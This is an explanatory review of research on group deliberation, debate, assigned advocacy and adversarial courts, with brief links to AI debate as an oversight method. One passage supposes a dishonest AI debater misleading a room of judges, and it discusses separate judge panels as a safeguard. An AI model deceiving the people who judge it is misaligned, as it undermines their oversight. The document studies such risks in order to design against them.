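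Neither result will hold for every crowd. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends partly on how the first estimates are distributed.

### Facts that only one member has

People who meet to make a decision often know different things, and sharing them should be the best reason to meet. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups often fail to share them. They used a task now called a *hidden profile*, in which the facts everyone knows favour a worse option, and the group can identify the best one only by pooling the facts that each member alone knows.

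Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, built one around an airline that wants to hire a pilot. Three committee members choose between candidates A, B, C and D. The researchers wrote ten facts about each candidate and distributed them as follows, with B and D the same as A:

| Who has the facts | Candidate A | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
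| All three members | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Member X only | 2 bad | 2 good |
| Member Y only | 2 bad | 2 good |
| Member Z only | 2 bad | 2 good |
| Each member's total | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| The group's total | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

C is better than A, but each member's share of the facts makes A look better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that 87% of students picked C when given all the facts, compared with 11% when given only one member's share.

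In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did so when the facts formed a hidden profile. Other researchers have replicated this finding several times. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave their groups a hint that real committees rarely get, telling them that each member had facts the others lacked and that one candidate was clearly the best, but the groups still did badly.

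Groups fail partly because they compare preferences and start bargaining before they have gone through the facts. One of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups chose a pilot without mentioning a single fact about any candidate. When groups do discuss the facts, they favour those everyone already has, since three people can bring up a shared fact and only one can bring up a private one. The groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the private ones. Members also more often repeated facts that supported the candidate they already preferred.

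Disagreement before the meeting helped a great deal. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked each student for a preference first and then assembled the groups accordingly.

| Members' preferences beforehand | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They preferred different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
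| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Someone who already prefers C would obviously help, but disagreement raised the success rate from 7% to 26% even in groups where nobody began with the right answer. If one member argues for A and another for B, each has a reason to bring up the other candidate's faults, and C begins to look better by comparison. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed from the start. Even the disagreeing groups with no supporter of C talked more about C than the groups that agreed.

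The evidence for this effect is not strong. A difference as large as that between 7% and 26% would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and in Stasser and Titus's study, groups with built-in disagreement succeeded less often than the rest (12% compared with 24%). But Stasser and Titus only handed out facts that were meant to make people disagree, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues checked that people did disagree. There is also reason for caution about the 62%, because the researchers could not assign a preference for C at random. Students who preferred C after seeing only six of the ten facts about each candidate may have been better at the task in other ways.

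A debate between advocates for A and B may expose the faults of both, but a judge who must choose between them cannot pick C.

### Group polarisation

When members of a group agree at the start, discussion often makes their views more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*, a name that can mislead because the shift happens within a single group. Two opposed camps will move apart in this way if each talks only among its own members.

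One proposed cause of groups becoming more extreme is the arguments that their members hear. If most members favour a new bridge, most of the reasons they mention will favour it too. Suppose each of five members knows three reasons for the bridge and one against, and each reason doubles or halves the odds that it is a good idea. Starting from even odds, every member is 80% confident. If all their reasons are different, the group will hear 15 reasons in favour and five against, and the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. The members are right to become more confident if their reasons are a fair sample of those that exist. If they all know the *same* four reasons, they have learnt nothing from each other and should still be 80% confident. If they become more confident anyway, they are counting the same evidence several times.

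The other proposed cause is social comparison. People want others in their group to approve of them. Someone who thought of herself as a keen supporter of the bridge may find that everyone else is just as keen, and move further to stand out or keep up. She only needs to know the others' positions, not their reasons. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment saw each other's positions and moved towards the middle, but they were anonymous and earned money for accuracy, so they had little to gain by looking committed.

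Both processes can operate in the same discussion, and neither necessarily leads the group away from the truth. Navajas and colleagues compared the way their groups moved apart with group polarisation, yet the crowd became more accurate. The risk of being led astray is greatest when every group leans the same way, because averaging across groups can't cancel the shift. Disagreement within a group also helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Smith, Tindale and Dugoni in which groups with dissent polarised less.

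Organised deliberation tries to counter both causes. The best-known form is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers give a random sample of citizens a questionnaire on their opinions, then send them briefing materials with the case for each side. The participants talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, they fill in the questionnaire again in private.

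A random sample and balanced materials expose participants to arguments that a group of like-minded friends wouldn't hear. Moderators keep a few talkative members from taking over and draw out the others, who may know facts that nobody else does. Participants don't have to reach a consensus, and they have less reason to impress anyone because they fill in the questionnaire privately. Navajas and colleagues present their method as an extension of this idea, with many small groups talking at once because a whole country can't hold one conversation.

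Because organisers of deliberative polls change all these things together, a shift in opinion doesn't show which of them mattered. The briefing materials alone might have had the same effect on someone who read them at home. The polls also usually deal with policies, so researchers can't score the changes of mind for accuracy.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group without a dissenter can appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone asked to argue against the option the group favours. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely held a minority view. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had seemed mainly to make listeners think of more support for their original opinion.

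Nemeth and colleagues tested three versions of the devil's advocate role. Listeners knew that the advocate agreed with her assigned case, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. Sincere dissenters led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. This is most surprising for the advocate who believed her case, because she differed from a sincere dissenter in little besides the assignment. Listeners may treat an assigned case as an exercise that they don't have to answer.

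Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy seems to conflict with this. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also write that devil's advocacy leads to better decisions than expert advice without any conflict. They say the same of *dialectical inquiry*, in which someone presents a complete rival to the original plan.

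The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. The tasks also differed. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, participants received an expert's proposals on paper or video, with or without a challenge to them, and then drew up strategies for a company. A critic who appears only on paper can point out a flaw in the plan but can't answer questions about it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that such techniques structure the discussion, which could account for the benefit.

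Another experiment suggests that assigned and sincere dissent may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives, and measured how far they persisted with a losing one. Groups persisted less when their members had disagreed beforehand and they also had a devil's advocate. Abandoning a losing investment isn't always the right decision, so the result doesn't show that these groups chose better.

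*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Nemeth in Behavioral Scientist, takes the harder position that playing devil's advocate doesn't work. If Schwenk was right that an appointed critic is better than none, that is poor advice for a group in which nobody disagrees.

Experiments that assign sides to AI debaters also rely on appointed dissenters. But the judges only have to choose between two answers, which is easier than coming up with their own solutions, as Nemeth and colleagues' participants had to.

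### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

People's goals in an argument can also affect how they see the question. Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*, paired people who disagreed about controversial subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and had them argue in an online chat room in three four-minute exchanges. The researchers told some pairs to outperform each other and others to learn as much as they could from each other. After each exchange, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that, since people hold opposite views on the issue, at least one side must be wrong.

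People who argued to win gave an average rating of 4.24, and people who argued to learn gave 3.39. A separate group who rated the issues without arguing averaged 4.44, close to the argue-to-win group. The difference therefore came from trying to learn, which made people less inclined to think that the question had one right answer.

The effect appeared even when people only prepared for an exchange that never took place, although it was smaller (4.76 against 4.33). People were about equally confident in their own position under either instruction. The effect also persisted when Fisher and colleagues asked directly whether there was an objectively true answer, which avoided the awkwardness of calling a partner wrong. Answering questions from an opponent's point of view made no difference (4.48 against 4.47), so greater sympathy for the other side is an unlikely explanation.

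These experiments did not measure accuracy, so they don't show that either way of arguing is better at finding the truth. A person who argues to learn may better understand a question that is partly a matter of taste or values, but she may be too quick to decide that both sides have a point when the question has a definite answer. Fisher and colleagues suggest that determined opponents can improve an argument over time by attacking its weak points. They also cite unpublished work by two of their group in which people who argued to win produced better arguments.

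### Discussion before independent votes

Discussion is most useful when the members of a group know different things and some of them sincerely disagree, but it also makes them more alike. To limit this effect, members can write down their answers before they talk, so that a lone dissenter's view is on record before she hears the others, and vote privately afterwards. Navajas and colleagues' data support the private vote. Averages of the guesses people made alone after discussion were, on the whole, more accurate than averages of the answers their groups had agreed on, though this varied with the question.

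In the *Delphi method*, members send their estimates and reasons to a moderator instead of meeting. The moderator passes them on anonymously, and everyone then revises their estimates. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two.

People who have all heard the same discussion don't vote fully independently, even by secret ballot. This matters for AI debates with several judges, such as those of Carro and colleagues, who used groups of three or four people to keep the method efficient. If a dishonest debater misleads everyone in the room, adding more judges there will only make the wrong verdict look more certain. Separate debates on the same question, each with its own judges, would give the error a chance to cancel out, unless the debaters can produce the same error every time.

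## Field studies of public debates, their audiences and their speakers

Researchers convened most of the groups described so far and chose what they discussed. Election debates, staged public debates, online forums and debating tournaments take place whether or not anybody studies them, and the people in them often have their own reasons to care about the outcome. However, the questions they argue about seldom have an agreed answer, so field studies can usually measure how many people changed their minds but not whether the changes were for the better.

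### Televised election debates

People settle on a candidate as an election approaches, with or without a debate. When a study compares polls from before and after a debate, the change it finds might therefore have happened anyway.

In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) pooled national surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. Interviewers asked a new set of people every day how they intended to vote, then asked the same people after the election how they had voted. The two answers matched for 71% of voters interviewed sixty days before an election, and this share rose by 17 percentage points by the last day.

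The surveys covered 56 televised debates in 31 of the elections. Because the debates took place different numbers of days before the election, Le Pennec and Pons could separate their effect from the usual rise in the share of consistent voters during a campaign. For example, if 80.0% of voters interviewed the day before a debate are consistent and 80.6% of those interviewed the day after are, the debate has probably contributed nothing, because two days of an ordinary campaign would raise the figure by about that much.

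Their measure can also detect changes that cancel out in the polls. If a debate permanently moves five voters from candidate A to candidate B and five from B to A, the totals stay the same, but all ten now intend to vote the way they eventually will, so consistency rises.

Le Pennec and Pons found that debates had no significant effect on the consistency between people's stated voting intentions and their final votes, or on the gap between the vote shares those intentions predicted and the final result. The estimates were precise. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, an average debate would account for 3% of the rise in consistency over the last two months, or about one voter in 200. They also found no effect among people who said they had watched, among those most likely to decide late, in close races, or for the first debate of a campaign. Lesser-known candidates gained support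 over the campaign as a whole, but not from the debates.

Debates may affect opinions even when they don't change votes. A viewer may learn where a candidate stands on pensions, or come to think less of both candidates, and still vote as she had planned. In New York in 2005, Mullainathan, Washington and Azari encouraged a random selection of voters to watch a mayoral debate. They found no significant effect on what people thought of the candidates, but acknowledged that news coverage and later conversations might explain this.

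The timing of the interviews matters too. Le Pennec and Pons measured effects one to three days after a debate. They cite a laboratory experiment by Fridkin and colleagues in which watching the last American presidential debate of 2004 live immediately and substantially changed people's opinions of the candidates. Le Pennec and Pons infer that such effects fade quickly. An effect that built up over several weeks, as people discussed the debate, would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the rest of the campaign.

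An average over 56 debates can also hide a debate that had an unusually large effect. Some effects could cancel out even in this measure, because consistency rises when a debate moves a voter to her final choice and falls when it moves her away from that choice for a few days.

Finally, voters in these countries already had plenty of other information. Le Pennec and Pons point to two experiments in low-income democracies in which debates between parliamentary candidates substantially affected how people voted, and suggest that voters there had little political information to begin with. This fits the experiments on groups whose members hold different facts, since a debate should change more minds when it tells people something they didn't know.

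### Votes before and after a staged debate

In an Oxford-style debate, two teams argue for and against a motion in front of an audience that votes before and after the debate. The winner is the team whose share of the vote grows more. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed 108 debates that Intelligence Squared, a public debate series, held in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Opinions in the room can change a good deal during a single debate. When the motion was "Millennials don't stand a chance", the team in favour gained 20 percentage points and the team against gained 5, so the share of undecided voters must have fallen by 25 points.

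Audiences also seem to favor teams that respond to their opponents' points. Zhang and colleagues looked for words that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other team then used at least twice. By this measure, the winners took up more of their opponents' points than the losers did. In a sample of 50 such points, which three people checked by hand, the other team took up 26 to challenge them and only 7 to support them. The rest were unclear or were not shared points.

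Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict the winner from these patterns and from how far each team moved away from its prepared points. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 60% when they used the audience's laughter and applause. The number of words each team spoke predicted the winner no better than chance. These results are mildly encouraging for a method that relies on refutation, but the study can't show that engaging with opponents wins votes, because a team with the better case may find more to refute. Zhang and colleagues also did not assess whether the challenges were correct.

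The change in the audience's vote is a poor guide to the truth, partly because of how the scoring works. Suppose 70% of an audience supports a motion at the start, 10% opposes it and 20% is undecided. If the final vote is 75% to 25%, the team against the motion has gained 15 points and the team in favour only 5. The team against wins, although three-quarters of the audience disagrees with it. Zhang and colleagues write that measuring the change separates the debate from the audience's prior leaning, but it does so only partly, because a team that starts with 70% of the vote has fewer people left to win over.

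The audience also chose to come, and a keen supporter can help her side by claiming to be undecided in the first vote. The second vote comes straight after the debate, when any effect is likely to be greatest. Nobody asked a similar audience to read the same facts without a debate, so we can't tell from the votes what the exchange added. Most of the motions concern policies or predictions with no answer to check. The side in favour won 52 debates and the side against won 53, with three ties, but even a lopsided record would not have shown which side was right.

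### A forum where people ask to be persuaded

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. They must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and reply to their challengers. A poster who changes her mind awards a delta (Δ) to the reply that persuaded her and explains what changed. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues studied more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015.

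One poster argued that people should be allowed to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. A challenger asked who would decide what counted as reckless, and how courts would assign blame after a crash. A second challenger described driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up behind somebody doing 40, with barely enough time to react. Both objections were sensible, but only the second received a delta.

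Tan and colleagues looked at discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, to leave out posts that attracted little argument. In about 70% of these discussions, the poster did not report a changed view. That failure rate is high for people who had asked strangers to change their minds, but the other 30% or so is evidence against the common belief that nobody changes their mind in an argument on the internet.

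Most successes came early. Among posts with at least ten challengers, the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to succeed, but those in very long exchanges were not. The success rate was about 1 in 3,000 for challengers who wrote five replies to the poster, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more succeeded.

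Posters who are easily persuaded drop out of the count earlier, so these figures don't show that a fifth reply is useless. Someone who finds the second reply convincing can award a delta and stop arguing. By the fifth round, most of those left are people whom four rounds failed to move. To measure the effect of longer exchanges, researchers would have to vary their length at random. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims about any of their findings.

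The 30% also depends on who chooses to post. People who would never reconsider an opinion have little reason to post it on this forum, so the same arguments would probably change fewer minds elsewhere. But an opinion that someone defends in public may be harder to change than one she has hardly thought about. Posts that attracted more challengers were also more likely to end with a changed view. The delta records only that the poster said she had changed her mind, not how much she changed it or whether she still held the new view a month later.

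A poster's change of view also doesn't show that the new view is better. Readers are invited to argue against the post, so a poster who starts out right may hear from ten people who tell her she is wrong, while she alone defends her position. If she gives in, she gets the same credit for open-mindedness as someone who has corrected a mistake.

Tan and colleagues also compared successful and unsuccessful replies to the same post, choosing pairs that used similar words. A smaller share of the content words in the successful replies came from the original post, which may mean that these replies brought in new considerations. Successful replies were also longer, calmer and more likely to link to outside sources. The finding about links is consistent with the experiments in which AI systems reduced belief in conspiracy theories mainly by supplying evidence, but challengers who provided links may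 also have prepared better in other ways.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

Politicians and lawyers often believe in the cases they argue. This may be because arguing a case persuades them, or because they choose cases they already believe in. Researchers can separate the two explanations at university debating tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random. For *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two of them online.

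In each round, the debaters learnt the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. They filled in a survey, debated for about an hour and filled in another survey before they heard the result. The surveys measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, when its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
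- **Confidence.** They gave the probability that their side of the motion would win at least half of the debates taking place at the same time in other rooms. This left out their confidence in their own skill.
- **Attitudes.** They divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

The researchers paid for accurate answers to the first two, so debaters had a reason to report what they really believed. Before the tournament, those who would later argue for a motion gave the same answers about the facts, on average, as those who would argue against it. After 15 minutes of preparation, their average answers differed by the amounts in the table, where positive numbers mean that debaters leaned towards the side they had to argue.

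| What the surveys measured | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence, online tournaments only (percentage points) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was roughly a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory experiments. The evidence is weakest for attitudes, because the gap in donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. In a 2019 version of the paper that used only the first two tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues reported a clear shift in donations. The later online tournaments showed no such shift before the debate, possibly because the question about charities came last and the debaters were short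 of time.

The debate did not reverse the effect. None of the changes in the table between the first and second surveys was statistically significant. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so a smaller reduction could have gone unnoticed. The researchers asked about the facts again at the end of the online tournaments. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates, even though the debaters had since argued about other motions.

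The debaters took in their opponents' arguments, but their views didn't move much closer to their opponents' views. At the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 after it.

Factual disagreement along political lines did shrink. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the side in favour of a motion were 4.6 points more inclined than the others to believe facts that supported it, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Both figures are imprecise, but the contrast makes sense, because debaters' sides did not depend on their politics and many had just argued against their own. Exchanging arguments may bring people closer on questions where they aren't trying to win.

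The study had no control group of debaters who prepared a case but did not debate it, so nobody can tell whether debating sustained a bias that would otherwise have faded or limited one that would otherwise have grown. Schwardmann and colleagues also note that tournaments are extremely competitive, so their results may not extend to discussions where people want to agree.

### Why experience and money help so little

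Part of the effect probably comes from how people prepare. In the 15 minutes they had to prepare, debaters thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. That is natural when preparing a case, but they then seem to have judged the question as if they had looked equally hard for arguments on both sides. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the imbalance in arguments accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

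The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 points among more experienced ones, but there was no such difference in confidence. Offering €50 instead of €5 for an accurate answer made no clear difference to either gap. At the online tournaments, the adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8. So debaters show this bias even though people in the debating world can foresee it in others.

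Being assigned a side also made the debaters a little less accurate. The adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions, and their answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. Some of this difference may be because the adjudicators knew more to begin with. Both groups did worse than a person who answered "50%" to every question, who would have had a 75% chance under the scoring rule.

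People can become biased without arguing at all, so preparing a one-sided case can't be the whole explanation. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, told participants about Harrison, the finance chief of a manufacturing company. In one version, he had stolen $1.5 million. In another, he had donated the money to a children's hospital and hackers had altered the records. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to defend or prosecute him in a computer game. Defenders had to press the space bar as fast as possible whenever the word "guilty" appeared under his photograph, and prosecutors did the same for "innocent". The five best players in each role would receive $10.

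This is a minimal form of advocacy, since the players did not have to find evidence or make up arguments and already knew what Harrison had done. Even so, across ten experiments with 3,104 people, giving participants a reason to take a side changed their beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. In one experiment, the researchers warned people that their role might bias them and told them they had to judge Harrison accurately to win. The bias still appeared when people could earn money for forming true beliefs, and it appeared among professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it. Melnikoff and Strohminger concluded that the effect is automatic and that people can't control it.

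Spamann (2024) found something similar in a classroom exercise with law students, whose predictions about a case leaned towards the side they had to argue. The bias was no smaller when students were reminded that making predictions calls for a more neutral perspective than advocacy.

The bias varied in strength, even though it is described as automatic. The more experienced debaters showed less than half as much of it in their factual beliefs as the others, and its size varied greatly between motions. But none of these studies found a warning, payment or kind of training that removed it.

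### What follows for assigned sides

When organisers assign sides, they ensure that somebody presents each case. This is most useful when nearly everyone agrees, because a popular mistake may otherwise go unchallenged, as it did in the groups that accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Research on devil's advocates suggests that an assigned critic may be less effective than a sincere one, but if organisers rely on volunteers, the audience may hear only one case.

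Preparing a case for an assigned side makes speakers less impartial and worse at judging which side is right, and an hour of hearing the other side doesn't seem to correct this. A committee that wants to use assigned debate should therefore leave the decision to people who did not argue, or at least record the speakers' opinions before assigning sides. It should also not expect the two speakers to end up agreeing, or treat their continued disagreement as a sign that the question is still open, because the random assignment of sides may be all that pushed their opinions apart.

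The judge should also be careful about treating a speaker's conviction as evidence that the speaker is right. If being assigned a side is enough to make people believe in it, two opposing speakers can be equally sincere even though one of them is wrong. Some psychologists think people deceive themselves because it makes them more convincing. At the tournaments, adjudicators gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs suited their side, but the evidence for this was weak.

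Letting people choose their sides might not avoid the bias. Someone who picks the side she already believes in may persuade herself just as much, and she starts with a stronger opinion. The experiments compared only people assigned to opposite sides, so they don't show whether choosing a side reduces the bias. They also tested only people, so they can't show whether anything similar happens when an AI debater has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

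A lawyer has to argue her client's case as well as she can and also tell the client how likely it is to succeed. If the lawyers on both sides are too optimistic, their clients may turn down a settlement that would have left them both better off than going to court.

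## Courts and disputes between experts

In *adversarial* court procedure, the two parties investigate and each presents its own case to a judge or jury. England and the United States are the standard examples. In *inquisitorial* procedure, which people associate with continental Europe, the judge investigates. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) think this contrast is misleading because continental courts differ from American ones mainly in what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge is and how the court examines witnesses. Experiments usually compare pure forms of the two procedures, so their results apply to a real court only to the extent that it resembles one of those forms.

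### Who looks for the facts

Defenders of adversarial procedure often say that opposing lawyers find more facts than neutral investigators would. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested this claim. For *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in an invented case. Zemp had knocked Adams to the floor of a tavern, and Adams had then stabbed him with a piece of glass. The court had to decide whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

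The students bought facts from the experimenters with points they wanted to keep, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half of the students were partisans, who represented one man and expected to earn more if he won. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also set the share of facts that favoured a student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

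Partisans bought more facts than neutral students only when the evidence was going against them. Facing another partisan, they bought 27.5 facts on average when three-quarters of the evidence hurt their client and 17.0 when three-quarters of it helped. They reported almost nothing that hurt their client, whereas neutral students reported a fair sample of what they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would hear from both lawyers.

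| Evidence found for side A | Heard from two neutral lawyers | Heard when only A's lawyer is partisan | Heard from two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |

The judge would have heard between 18 and 20 different facts under every arrangement. But two partisan lawyers made a lopsided case look closer than it was, because the one with the weaker case had searched longer. Suppose a judge hears 20 facts, each doubling or halving the odds. The odds against Adams are 1,024 to 1 if 5 facts favor him and 15 go against him, but only 64 to 1 if 7 favor him and 13 go against him.

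Lind and colleagues point out that this helps if the first facts the lawyers found were lopsided by chance. If those facts were a fair sample, it hides the strength of the better case. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because no judge gave a verdict. As in the economists' models of disclosure, the students could withhold facts but not invent them.

A harder problem arises when one party withholds a damaging fact. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2000) compared how often each procedure revealed such facts. The inquisitorial procedure did so more often when only one party knew anything about the hidden fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it. This makes sense because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask about, while one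 without a clue adds little to what a judge can do alone.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached the similarly mixed conclusion that, in theory, neither procedure is always better. In their model, the parties know more than the judge but show only the evidence that helps them most, while an ideal inquisitorial judge averages a neutral sample. Suppose a house is worth £200,000 and appraisals have a standard deviation of £10,000. If the buyer and the seller each commission ten appraisals and show only the most helpful one, the court will typically see figures of about £185,000 and £215,000, and the midpoint will be correct. If the seller can afford only two appraisals, the higher one will typically be about £206,000 and the midpoint will fall to about £195,000, whereas the neutral average would not depend on who had more money.

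There is little evidence here. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experimental comparisons of the two procedures, dating from 1972 to 2014.

### Fairness and biased judges

In a 1972 experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind led some participants acting as judges to expect that the defendant was in the wrong before they heard the evidence. The expectation influenced their opinions less when two opposing lawyers presented the case than when a single neutral lawyer presented both sides. The facts were the same, so the difference came from how they were presented. This is limited evidence that opposition can help a judge who starts out biased, because the experimenters had only just created the bias. A belief held for years may be harder to set aside.

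People also tend to think that adversarial procedure is fairer. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that participants in experiments invariably preferred it, whatever procedure their own country used. Thibaut and Walker explained this by saying that people care about controlling what the judge hears on their behalf. This is a good reason to let them speak, but it is not evidence that the verdicts are more accurate.

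Ratings of fairness also depended on which side the evidence favored. In the 1973 experiment, neutral students thought a partisan opponent less fair than a neutral one when the evidence was balanced or against him, but not when it supported him. Partisans objected to a partisan opponent only when the evidence was against their own side. The review article *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts both how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe, much as being assigned a side distorted competitive debaters' beliefs.

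Professional judges do not argue for a side, but they have biases of their own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review experiments in which jurors and judges favoured evidence for what they already believed, let an irrelevant number influence a figure they had to set, and thought an event had been more predictable once they knew it had happened. Judges also use less information than they claim to. In one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants made their decisions. In real bail decisions, American judges released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct, as estimated by an algorithm, at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk.

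Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they write mainly about software that predicts reoffending. They also do not compare judges under the two procedures. But favouring evidence for an existing belief seems especially risky for a judge who investigates, since she also decides where to look.

### Rivals who agree on a test

Scientists who disagree can produce new evidence, which parties to a lawsuit usually can't do. In an *adversarial collaboration*, rivals design a study together, often with a neutral moderator, and agree in advance on what result would count against each of them. Neither can then dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the other side chose an unfair test.

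The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez used adversarial collaboration in the 1980s, before the method had a name. They had obtained conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals that they helped to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed four experiments and traced the conflict to how they had given people their assigned goals. Both sets of results had been right, because Latham had explained the reasons for a goal while Erez had only told people what it was. Daniel Kahneman independently developed a similar procedure about ten years later and made the term popular.

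The Cogitate Consortium tried the method on a much larger disagreement, testing two theories of consciousness in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and the theory's supporters expect to find the right kind of structure mainly at the back of the cortex.

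Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and committed to predictions beforehand. Laboratories that favoured neither theory collected the data. They showed 256 people clearly visible pictures, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of patients who already had them for medical reasons.

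| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back keep responding for as long as the picture is visible | Supported |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised with each other for as long | Not found |
| Global workspace | Frontal activity carries information about what the person sees | Found for the kind of picture, but little for some other details |
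| Global workspace | Frontal areas respond in a burst when the picture appears and again when it disappears | The second burst was mostly missing |

Each theory therefore failed at least one test that its own supporters had accepted, but none of them gave up their theory. Both groups emphasised the predictions that had succeeded and attributed the failures largely to the design or to the limits of the recordings. Such replies aren't necessarily evasive. The prediction about synchronised areas, for instance, assumes that the electrodes can detect any synchrony, so its failure could mean that the theory is wrong or that the electrodes missed the synchrony.

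The reaction outside the project was angrier. After the first results became public in 2023, 124 researchers who had not agreed to the test signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because they thought news coverage had presented it as the winner.

Latham and Erez disagreed about why two similar experiments had different results, so a few more experiments could settle the question. But the two theories of consciousness make claims far beyond anything the consortium measured. The project still produced a list of failed predictions that neither side can say its critics made up, which an ordinary exchange of papers might not have done.

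### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, tried to find out whether people who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction could persuade each other. Nobody can run an experiment to settle that disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the first attempt. Over four months in 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Some were experts on these subjects, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw other teams' reasoning.

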